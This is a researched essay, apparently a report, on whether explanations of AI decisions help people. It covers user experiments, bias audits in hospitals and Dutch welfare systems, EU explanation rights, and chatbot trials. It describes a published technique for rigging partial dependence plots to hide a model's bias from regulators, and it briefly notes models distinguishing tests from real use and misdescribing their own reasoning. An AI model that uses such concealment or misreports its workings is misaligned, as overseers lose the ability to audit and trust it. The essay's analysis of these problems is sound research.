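| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Person with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
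| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | Person with generative AI against person alone | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | Person with generative AI against the better of the two | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

### A hundred decisions

An invented example shows how an explanation can fail to help even when people pay attention to it. An AI system advises on 100 yes-or-no cases and is right on 80 of them. If a person accepts right advice with probability a and wrong advice with probability b, the expected number of correct decisions is

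80a + 20(1 − b),

because rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question leaves the right one.

If an AI gives correct advice on 80 of 100 decisions, a person who accepts 80% of the advice, good and bad alike, makes 68 correct decisions by accepting 64 correct answers and rejecting 4 wrong ones. If an explanation makes all the advice more convincing and the person accepts 90% of it, the number of correct decisions rises to 74 (72 + 2). But the number of wrong answers the person accepts, which is a measure of overreliance, also rises from 16 to 18. Researchers could therefore conclude that the explanation helped or did harm, depending on whether they measured accuracy or overreliance.

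| How the person treats the advice | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 80% of all advice | 64 | 4 | 68 |
| Accepts 90% of all advice | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| Accepts all advice | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Accepts 90% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice | 72 | 10 | 82 |

A person who can't distinguish good advice from bad can score 80 at most, by accepting everything, which only matches the AI system. To beat it, a person has to reject more wrong answers than right ones. In the last row, the person rejects ten wrong answers and eight right ones, and so scores 82.

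Making advice more convincing raises accuracy only if the advice is usually right. If the system is right in 30 of 100 cases, someone who accepts 80% of its advice makes 24 correct decisions by accepting right advice and 14 by rejecting wrong advice, for a total of 38. Someone who accepts 90% makes 27 + 7 = 34.

### Telling good advice from bad

How well people tell good advice from bad seems to depend on how well they can do the task themselves. In the 2024 meta-analysis, when people were better than the AI system, the two together outperformed either alone by 0.46 on average, but when the system was better, the two together did worse than the system alone by 0.54.

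In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), 225 participants classified birds, satellite images and hotel reviews that might be fake. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, people alone identified 81% of the birds correctly and the AI system alone 73%, but together they reached 90%. On the reviews, people alone scored 55%, little better than guessing, and the AI system alone scored 73%. Together they scored 69%, which is worse than the system alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the system.

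Cabrera and colleagues also told some participants how accurate the system was on particular kinds of cases. This made their decisions more accurate, partly because it helped them notice the system's failures. People given such a description learn when to be suspicious, even though they get no reasons for any output. They need to know this to reject the 20 wrong answers and keep the 80 right ones.

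An explanation can improve a decision if it lets someone check the AI's answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations rarely help a person and an AI together do better than either alone, because they seldom allow such a check. A route drawn through a maze is easy to check, even for someone who would have taken ten minutes to find it. But a loan officer given a list of the factors behind a loan recommendation can check that the applicant missed a payment but can't check whether she will repay the next loan.

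People who can't check each answer might still learn from experience when to trust the advice, but most experiments give them no chance to. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten had any condition in which participants learned the right answer after each case. A typical experiment was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice.

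When people had explanations but no feedback on outcomes, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, though the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations may help people who can learn from outcomes how reliable the system is. This is plausible, but none of the experiments assigned feedback at random, and those that provided it may have differed in other ways. The idea would also be hard to apply in lending, where officers wait months to learn whether a borrower repays.

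### Clinicians with a biased model

Explanations would be especially valuable if they warned people that a model had learned a bad rule. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 clinicians in 13 American states (*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, *JAMA*, 2023).

The clinicians read descriptions of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged the likelihood that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They assessed two patients without AI and six with it. Three of those six came with predictions from a standard model, and the other three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased version, for example, tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly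 assigned some clinicians to also see explanations, which were heatmaps of the areas of the X-ray that had most influenced the model.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The heatmaps made up for about two of the 11 points lost, but the confidence interval for that improvement runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so they may have made no difference.

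A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but not how they influenced it. To discover the bias towards old age, a clinician would have had to notice that the highlighted areas had little to do with pneumonia, guess what they did have to do with, and trust that guess over the model, which is a lot to expect during a diagnosis. Clinicians might do better with training or clearer explanations, but the experiment gives no support for relying on heatmaps of this kind as a safeguard.

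In the experiment, the quality of the advice also mattered more than its presentation. The difference between a standard and a biased model was about 14 points in both groups, far larger than any effect of the heatmaps.

### Right advice with a wrong explanation

An explanation can also be wrong when the advice is right. Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed how it had added two numbers, though the method it described was a sound way to add. Other faulty explanations might teach the reader something false.

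*Don't Be Fooled* (2025) reports an experiment with 160 participants, some of whom received correct advice with incorrect explanations. These participants performed worse while working with the AI system and also when they later did the task on their own. They had picked up flawed ways of reasoning from the explanations.

Suppose a system identifies a bird correctly but explains its answer by the colour of the legs, when the shape of the beak distinguishes the species. A beginner who accepts the explanation gets that bird right but learns to look at the legs, so she misidentifies a similar bird when she is next alone. An experiment that counted correct answers only while people had the system's help would miss most of this harm. Meta-analyses can miss it too, since most of the results they pool are scores from the assisted task.

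### Explanations written by language models

A language model can write several fluent paragraphs supporting any recommendation, and those paragraphs may not describe what caused the recommendation. Unlike a heatmap, which a clinician has to interpret, a written explanation is already a complete argument.

*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers at Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington. In it, 228 experienced evaluators screened real entries to MIT Solve, a competition for projects that address social problems. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some saw the same recommendation with a written explanation. The researchers compared the evaluators' decisions with those of an independent expert panel.

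Recommendations on their own improved the evaluators' decisions. When the recommendations came with written explanations, evaluators followed them more often, but their decisions were no better than those of evaluators who worked without AI. They were especially likely to follow advice to reject entries, including ones the panel thought should have gone through. The researchers think the evaluators read the persuasive text instead of checking the entries themselves.

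In the 100 cases, the explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong advice. If both had increased equally and most of the advice was right, accuracy should have risen. It did not, which suggests that the explanations increased acceptance of wrong advice more, or that they were most persuasive in the cases where the model was least reliable.

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), which appears to describe an earlier analysis of the same experiment, reports that on subjective criteria, evaluators followed explained recommendations 12 percentage points more often than unexplained ones. Experts were affected as much as non-experts. But mouse tracking showed that evaluators who engaged more closely with the model's objections on objective criteria overruled the model more often, especially when its recommendation came with an explanation. So a written explanation may help people who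 check its claims, but mislead those who rely on it instead of checking.

The press headline overstates the experiment's findings. Evaluators who saw explanations did worse than those who saw only the recommendation, which is a reason not to add explanations automatically. But this doesn't show that they did worse than they would have done without any AI. The expert panel is also an imperfect standard, because nobody yet knows which of the rejected projects would have succeeded.

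### Explanations that helped experts to delegate

In all the experiments above, people saw the advice and decided whether to follow it. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which professionals had to hand over a case before they knew what the AI system's output would be. The explanations described how the system worked in general, and participants saw them only once, at the start.

In the first experiment, 149 German estate agents each had to estimate the asking prices of four flats. They could make each estimate themselves or delegate it to the AI system. An estimate counted as accurate if it was within 10% of the actual price, and the ten best performers each won €50. All the agents received a short description of the system and three examples of its estimates. Agents in the explanation group also saw graphs of how the system's estimate changed with each feature of a flat,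 such as its size or the year it was built.

Agents who had not seen the graphs expected to get 54% of their estimates right but got about 11% right. Agents who had seen them expected to get 44% right and got about 14% right, so they were still far too confident, but less so. The improvement from 11% to 14% was small enough to be chance. Agents who had seen the graphs also delegated 54% of the flats instead of 41%, and the average error across all flats fell from about €335,000 to €184,000.

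The agents had become better at recognising which flats they would get wrong, but they had not learned to price flats better. For one of the four flats, they had to decide whether to delegate before seeing any details, and the graphs made no difference to the accuracy of their own estimates for that flat. Their opinion of the AI system also hardly changed.

The second experiment had 200 people from finance and insurance predict whether borrowers had repaid old loans. Those who saw explanations delegated 59% of the loans instead of 54%, and the share of correct predictions rose from 63% to 66%. Their confidence fell for all the loans but more for the difficult ones, as good delegation requires. It fell only when the system's reasoning differed from their own. An officer who learns that the system gives a lot of weight to something she ignores may begin to doubt her own judgement.

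This is a real benefit of explanation, and these experiments show how it comes about more clearly than most do. But the benefit comes from correcting overconfidence, so explanations might not help people who already doubt themselves too much. It also depends on the system being more accurate than the people using it. If the estate agents had delegated every flat to the system, their average error would have been about €114,000, well below the €184,000 they achieved with explanations. Perfect delegation would have lowered it only a little further, to about €92,000.

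### From a correct decision to a person's life

Nearly all these experiments measure whether a decision matches a recorded answer. The clinicians in the *JAMA* study diagnosed patients on paper, so their diagnoses changed no patient's treatment. The estate agents predicted asking prices, which may differ from what buyers paid. The delegation experiment used loans that a lender had already made, so it provides no information about applicants the lender turned away.

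Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. Suppose two loan officers each decide 82 cases out of 100 correctly. One makes all 18 mistakes by refusing people who would have repaid, and the other by lending to people who default. Their accuracy is the same, but the first has harmed applicants and the second has mainly harmed the lender. The MIT Solve experiment is unusual in separating wrong rejections from wrong approvals, which is how the researchers found that explanations led evaluators to reject good projects.

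People at work also have more reasons to ignore advice than participants in an experiment do. The South African loan officers often overruled the computer because they stood to lose if a borrower defaulted. An explanation that persuades an online participant with nothing at stake might have had little effect on them. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that people recruited through online task platforms gained less from AI than other participants did, so results from one group may not carry over to another.

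The participants in these experiments are nearly always decision-makers, not the people their decisions affect. An explanation that doesn't make a loan officer more accurate could still help an applicant find an error in her file and appeal. The three-group design can't detect this benefit because the applicant isn't in the experiment.

The recorded answer also doesn't settle what would have been best for the borrower. In an experiment on old loans, a borrower who defaulted counts as someone the officer should have refused, even though she may have used the money to repair her car and keep her job.

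## Audits of automated decisions: where the harm came from

Auditors study systems whose decisions already affect people. They compare what a system returned for different people, what officials or doctors then did and, where records exist, what happened afterwards. If people were harmed, the cause may lie in the label that developers trained the model to predict, in the data, in the model itself or in what an institution did with the output, so an explanation of the output may miss the cause completely.

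### A hospital programme that predicted cost

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complicated health needs extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one of the largest.

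The study used a large academic hospital's records of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The software gave every patient a yearly risk score. The hospital automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

Auditors often see only a system's outputs, but this team also had the inputs, the objective and the patients' later health, so they could compare the health of Black and White patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

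The software did not use race as an input. Its developers trained it to predict the cost of a patient's care in the following year, as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients.

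Suppose two patients each have four chronic conditions. One receives $8,000 of care a year. The other lives far from the clinic, puts off appointments and receives $6,200. A model that predicts both figures perfectly will rank the first patient higher, and if the cut-off is $7,000, only the first patient gets the extra nurse. A more accurate model would not help the second patient, because the cost predictions are already correct.

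Of the patients above the automatic cut-off, 17.7% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share to 46.5%. No hospital could select patients this way, because the simulation uses patients' illnesses during the year the score is meant to predict.

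The team also retrained the model on different labels, a change a developer could make. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model was trained to predict total cost, and 26.7% when it was trained to predict the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The second version was modestly worse at identifying high-cost patients. Those it selected accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the first.

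Doctors had the final say on many patients and could have corrected the scores, but they did so only slightly. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if doctors had picked at random among patients with the same scores, and 26.9% if they had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed that Black patients had more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores, 48,772 more in total. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

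The fault therefore lay in the label, and the audit revealed it by comparing scores with health records, separated by race. The audit did not measure effects on anyone's health. Hospitals assume that the sickest patients gain most from these programmes, but Obermeyer and colleagues point out that who gains most is a causal question. They showed that the hospital passed over sicker patients. We can infer that those patients ended up in worse health only from other evidence that such programmes work.

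### Whether social structure explains the score

A patient who asked why she had not been selected could have been told, accurately, that the software predicted her care would cost little because it had cost little the year before. This explanation might have reassured her. Feature attribution would have shown no contribution from race, because race was not an input.

*Beyond Model Interpretability* (Smart and Kasirzadeh, 2024) uses the hospital case to argue that understanding some outputs requires a "socio-structural" explanation, which describes the social conditions a model operates in. In an example borrowed from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, a teacher decides in advance that a class will get one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs, and Mary gets the A. She wrote an original and thoughtful paper, but this doesn't fully explain her grade, because under a different rule several good papers could have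 earned an A. A full explanation includes both the rule and the fact that her paper was the best.

The health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White ones, which is the hospital counterpart of the teacher's rule. The software learned from that spending and treated low cost as low need.

Smart and Kasirzadeh claim only that social structures "partially explain" outputs. The inputs and parameters completely determine a single score, and an engineer could calculate it without knowing anything about American history, so it would be wrong to say that only social structure can explain it. Social structure explains the pattern across many patients by accounting for why equally ill people have different inputs.

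A hypothetical hiring model deducts 0.1 points for each year of a career gap. In the example, 40% of women have gaps averaging 2.5 years, while 10% of men have gaps averaging one year. The average deduction is therefore 0.10 points for women (0.4 × 2.5 × 0.1) and 0.01 points for men (0.1 × 1 × 0.1). A candidate can learn her own deduction from an ordinary explanation of the model, but to find out why women lose ten times as much on average, she would have to look at who takes time off to raise children.

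The hospital case supports the argument less fully than it seems to. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest many reasons for the gap in spending, including poor transport, demands from jobs and children, distrust of doctors, and doctors' prejudice. They did not establish how much each reason mattered, and the manufacturer removed most of the disparity without knowing this. Smart and Kasirzadeh did not run any explanation method on the software, so their statement that such a method would point to cost and miss the racial bias is a plausible but untested prediction.

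A statistical test may not need a theory of society to find such a problem, but somebody first has to suspect that cost and need differ, and that they differ by race. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a test called AEquity, which its developers tried on the same problem with only 1,024 patients. They report that it could pick out the least biased of three labels: total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. To do this, they had to give the test each patient's race and a set of alternative labels. Knowledge of social structure helps people choose which comparisons to make and find remedies outside the model, such as transport to clinics.

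Changing the model's inputs is another possible repair, besides changing the label. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the hospital case to study how the choice of inputs affects which patients are identified by a score when the label is biased.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority used a risk model to select childcare benefit claims that might be fraudulent. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

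According to Amnesty International, the model flagged people without Dutch nationality more often, adapted itself from past results and had no meaningful human oversight. Families fell into debt. Some lost their homes, and others went through divorce or mental illness.

A model that learns from its own results can make one group seem more error-prone than another when both make errors at the same rate. Suppose two groups of 1,000 parents submit one claim per parent, and 5% of the claims in each group contain an error. Officials check 400 claims from the first group and find 20 errors, then check 100 from the second and find 5. If the system treats unchecked claims as correct, the first group appears to make four times as many errors (2% against 0.5%), so the model sends even more of that group's claims for checking.

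Much of the damage came from what officials did after a family was selected for a check. For years they applied the benefit law on an all-or-nothing basis, which a Dutch parliamentary committee criticised in its 2020 report *Unprecedented Injustice*. A family that had received €10,000 but could not document €300 of its own contribution might have to repay the whole €10,000. Some parents also came under suspicion because officials were investigating their childcare agency, so the model did not select all of the 35,000 people.

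An explanation of the risk score would have been more useful here than in the American hospital, because nationality was one of the model's inputs and a list of those inputs would have alarmed a lawyer. But a family could not have learned from it why a missing €300 meant a debt of €10,000. That rule came from the officials' reading of the law, and journalists, members of parliament and the families' lawyers exposed it by pursuing individual cases.

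### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Officials in Amsterdam knew this history when they began designing Smart Check in 2019. They wanted a model that would pick out the welfare applications that deserved an investigation. Investigators can ask for an applicant's bank statements, summon her to a meeting or visit her home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought it could spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

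The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", the kind of readable model that Rudin recommends. It adds up contributions from its inputs, like the invented lender's points table, but learns those contributions from data. Smart Check had 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as inputs such as postcodes that could stand in for ethnicity. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes an eight-month audit that the journalists carried out with the city's help.

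Before using the model on anyone, the city tested it on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had experts re-investigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also checked its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women.

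Whether the original model was unfair, and to whom, depends on the measure. Lighthouse's figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants include the following.

| Measure for the original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
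| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three measures. They did better on one, because flags on them were more often justified. The city chose to equalise the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

No imperfect model could equalise all four measures. Judging from the figures, the people who labelled this dataset thought about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants warranted an investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch. If a model flagged 40% of each group and was wrong about 35% of those it flagged, it would wrongly flag 14 in every 100 applicants from each group. But only 40 in every 100 non-Dutch applicants did not warrant an investigation, so the model would wrongly flag 35% of them. For Dutch applicants, it would be 14 out of 53, or 26%. A model that becomes more accurate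 for the worse-treated group can improve on several measures at once, so the mathematics doesn't support Lighthouse's stronger claim that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another.

To correct the model, the city changed how much weight past cases had in training. Among applicants who had warranted an investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to the others. It did the opposite for applicants who had not warranted one. In a new test, the gap in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants nearly disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened.

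### What the pilot found

From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications, and this time investigators acted on the results. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly any better than the caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The city announced in late November that it would shelve the project.

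Accounts differ on why the city ended the pilot. Lighthouse presents the decision as a response to these results. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, describes the pilot as positive on its chosen measures. It says the city council ended the pilot because of concerns it shared with the Participation Council, a committee that represents people on benefits. In March 2022, that committee had called for the experiment to end, partly because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Both reasons may have played a part. Lighthouse's account has more evidence behind it, because the journalists obtained the number of correct and incorrect flags for each group. But the city produced those numbers itself and could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

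The training data probably caused the excess of investigations. More than half of the roughly 3,400 past investigations in it were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. A model trained on such data will flag too many people in the wider population unless someone raises the cut-off, which Lighthouse thinks could easily have fixed the problem. It is less clear why the bias changed direction. The applicants in the pilot may have differed from those in the earlier tests, or the correction may have been too strong for them. Lighthouse gives no margin of error for the gaps, so chance could also account for some of the change.

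The possible sources of harm in this case were a subjective label, unrepresentative training data and a poorly chosen cut-off. Anyone could read how much each input added to an applicant's score, but nobody has explained why the errors shifted from one group to another. An applicant could have learned that her number of addresses had raised her score without learning that women were being wrongly flagged more often. To find that out, investigators had to check the flagged applications and someone had to sort the results by gender, which the model did not use.

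The readable design still had benefits. Members of the Participation Council could see which inputs the city was considering and persuaded it to remove some, including age. Journalists could run the model on an invented applicant.

According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the city would determine after the pilot whether the new way of working was better for Amsterdam's citizens. The pilot was not a proper test of this because the model replaced the caseworkers entirely, so there were no caseworker decisions from the same months to compare with the model's. If the city had randomly assigned half the applications to caseworkers, it could have compared their screening with the model's, including how many people each wrongly sent to investigators.

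### A fair-looking plot of an unfair model

While Amsterdam opened its model to outsiders, a company that wants to hide what its model does can give regulators a technically correct but misleading explanation. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2024) shows how to do this with partial dependence plots, which insurers use to show how a model's output varies with one input. The association of American state insurance regulators expects plots of this general kind from insurers that use certain complex models.

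To find the plot's value at age 20, an analyst changes the age in every customer's record to 20, leaves everything else alone and averages the model's outputs:

PD(20) = (1/n) Σ f(20, rest of record i).

Some of the altered records describe impossible people, such as a 20-year-old who has held a driving licence for 40 years. The model never prices insurance for such people, so its owner can change its outputs for these records without affecting any customer.

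Xin and colleagues first trained a classifier to distinguish realistic records from unrealistic ones. Their modified model returns the original output for a realistic record and an invented number for an unrealistic one. The invented number is whatever brings the average to the desired value. If a share λ of the altered records is unrealistic, the original outputs for the realistic ones average ρ, and the owner wants the plot to show T, then the invented output is

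γ = (T − (1 − λ)ρ) / λ.

For example, suppose the original model predicts 0.20 claims a year for realistic 20-year-olds and the average for all customers is 0.14. If 40% of the altered records are unrealistic, the owner sets their output to (0.14 − 0.6 × 0.20) / 0.4 = 0.05. The plot then shows the overall average, 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. Doing the same at every age produces a flat line, as if age made no difference, even though real 20-year-olds still get a prediction of 0.20.

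The researchers tried this on 99,918 French motor-insurance records, using a model that predicted claims from 14 inputs, and flattened the plots for the driver's age and the vehicle's value. They did the same for age and race with the records of 5,855 people in Florida who had been assessed with the COMPAS score. The classifier sometimes mistakes a real person's record for an unrealistic one, which changes that person's prediction. The model's owner therefore has to trade a flatter plot against keeping the original predictions. In a simulation with only weak correlations between inputs, the modified model kept about 92% of them.

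The experiment shows that a neutral plot is poor evidence that a model treats people alike, but Xin and colleagues do not claim to have caught an insurer using the trick. It fails if a regulator can read the code, and an analyst can often see traces of it by plotting a separate curve for every customer instead of only the average. A difference between ages is not always unlawful either, since young drivers may have more accidents.

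The same plots can mislead honest companies. If a model charges young men €50 more than average and young women €50 less, and there are equal numbers of each, the plot for age can be flat without any tampering.

In an article for the Wharton School, Huang and Hooker advise companies to examine a model's outputs for real groups of customers, such as drivers in each age band. The auditors in the hospital and Amsterdam cases did something similar. Such a comparison reveals differences in treatment, but someone still has to work out whether differences in risk justify them.

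### What European law grants the person affected

An applicant or patient can't usually carry out an audit, but in the European Union she can ask about her own case. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. If a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can put her side of the case, contest the decision and demand that a human step in.

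Article 15 of the GDPR lets people obtain the data an organisation holds on them. People subject to automated decisions covered by Article 22 can also obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation.

The EU Court of Justice largely settled the argument over whether people are entitled to an explanation of automated decisions on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit inadequate. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a complicated formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough.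 The court suggested that a company could tell the person how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

If a company says that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must submit the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. This gives someone outside the company a chance to look at the model, which could matter if the company's own explanation is misleading.

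A lender might try to escape these rules by having an employee sign every refusal. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21, 2023), the court ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Whether Article 22 applies is less clear for a system such as Smart Check, where a flag leads to an investigation and an official decides afterwards.

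Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of these cases because it includes decisions that are not fully automated. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a system the law classes as high-risk, a category that includes many systems used in credit, employment and public benefits. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and for the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

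Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, entered into force a few days earlier and moved the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, so postponing them does not by itself postpone the right to an explanation. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and a lender could argue that it has no practical force until the high-risk rules apply. An applicant who wants an explanation before then can rely more safely on the GDPR.

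### What a person can do with the explanation

The applicant who scored 580 could act on the kind of explanation the court described. If the lender tells her that she would have scored 615 without the late payment, she can check whether the late payment was hers. If it belonged to someone with a similar name, the GDPR entitles her to have the record corrected, and she would get the loan. If it was hers but she was in hospital at the time, she can tell the person who reviews the decision. If there is nothing to dispute, she at least knows what to avoid before she applies again.

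She still would not know whether the score was right, what the loan would have done for her, or whether the lender wrongly refuses applicants from her neighbourhood more often than applicants from elsewhere.

An explanation in the same form would have been almost useless to a patient in the American hospital, even if European law had applied there. The hospital could have told her truthfully that she would have been given a place if her care had cost more the year before, but she could not change what it had cost. The important fact was that Black patients with her score were sicker than White patients with the same score. She could not have learned this from her own file, and Article 15 does not entitle her to anyone else's.

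Groups can sometimes challenge a system without explaining any individual output. In February 2020, a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud, because it violated the right to private and family life. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories*, the judges noted a risk that the system would make biased connections based on people's low income or immigration background. They acted on that risk without a count of the people the system had harmed.

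## Trials and usage records: what chatbots do to the people who use them

Auditors can look up what a lender or a welfare office decided, but when someone asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband, she makes the decision herself, usually where the chatbot's developer can't see it. Developers therefore rely heavily on tests before release, which is risky because of the evaluation gap. Bengio and colleagues write that test results often seem to overstate a model's practical usefulness, because tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a test may miss dangerous behaviour.

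OpenAI has published figures that roughly measure the gap. In October 2025 it updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives results from deliberately difficult test conversations and from real traffic. The table counts replies that did not fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines.

| Subject of the conversation | Faulty replies on the test, before and after | Fall on the test | Estimated fall in real traffic |
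|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 73%, then 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23%, then 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50%, then 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The test exaggerated the improvement for psychosis and emotional reliance but not for suicide, so nobody could correct test results by a standard amount. OpenAI cautions that error rates on such hard cases do not represent ordinary use. Even the last column counts replies rather than people, and a reply can follow every guideline and leave the user no better off.

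### Four weeks of daily conversation

A randomised trial can measure how chatbots affect their users. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked American adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three kinds of chatbot with three kinds of conversation. The chatbot used text, a neutral voice or an expressive, "engaging" voice. The conversations were on any topic, a set impersonal topic or a set personal topic, such as what the person was most grateful for.

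The differences between the groups were small. For the same amount of daily use, people with a voice chatbot ended the month 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than people with a text chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 4. That is about a twentieth of the standard deviation in participants' loneliness at the start, which was 0.77. They were also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, by 0.07 to 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Discussing personal topics left people 0.03 points lonelier than open conversation did, but 0.06 points less dependent.

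Even these results are weakened by comparing people "for the same amount of daily use". Participants were randomly assigned to text or voice, but the voice affected how long they used the chatbot. They averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Someone who typed for six minutes was therefore unusually keen for the text group, while someone who spoke for six minutes was typical of the engaging-voice group. Matching them on time compares different kinds of people, which randomisation was meant to prevent.

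Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month across the groups. Neither change can be attributed to the chatbot, because every group used one. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both. An earlier one-week study, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), also shows that a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. Participants felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot, but loneliness also fell over the week in the control group.

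The most quoted finding is that heavier users fared worse. Each additional standard deviation of daily use was associated with 0.03 points more loneliness, 0.05 points less socialising (on a scale from 0 to 5) and 0.10 points more emotional dependence. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the five-minute minimum. Someone whose friends moved away in the second week might have become lonelier and therefore talked to ChatGPT more.

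Only 981 (39%) of the 2,539 people who enrolled are in the results. The researchers excluded anyone who skipped the task three days running, wrote very little or missed a survey deadline. The results would therefore leave out people who quit because the chatbot made them miserable, as well as people who quit because they were busy with friends.

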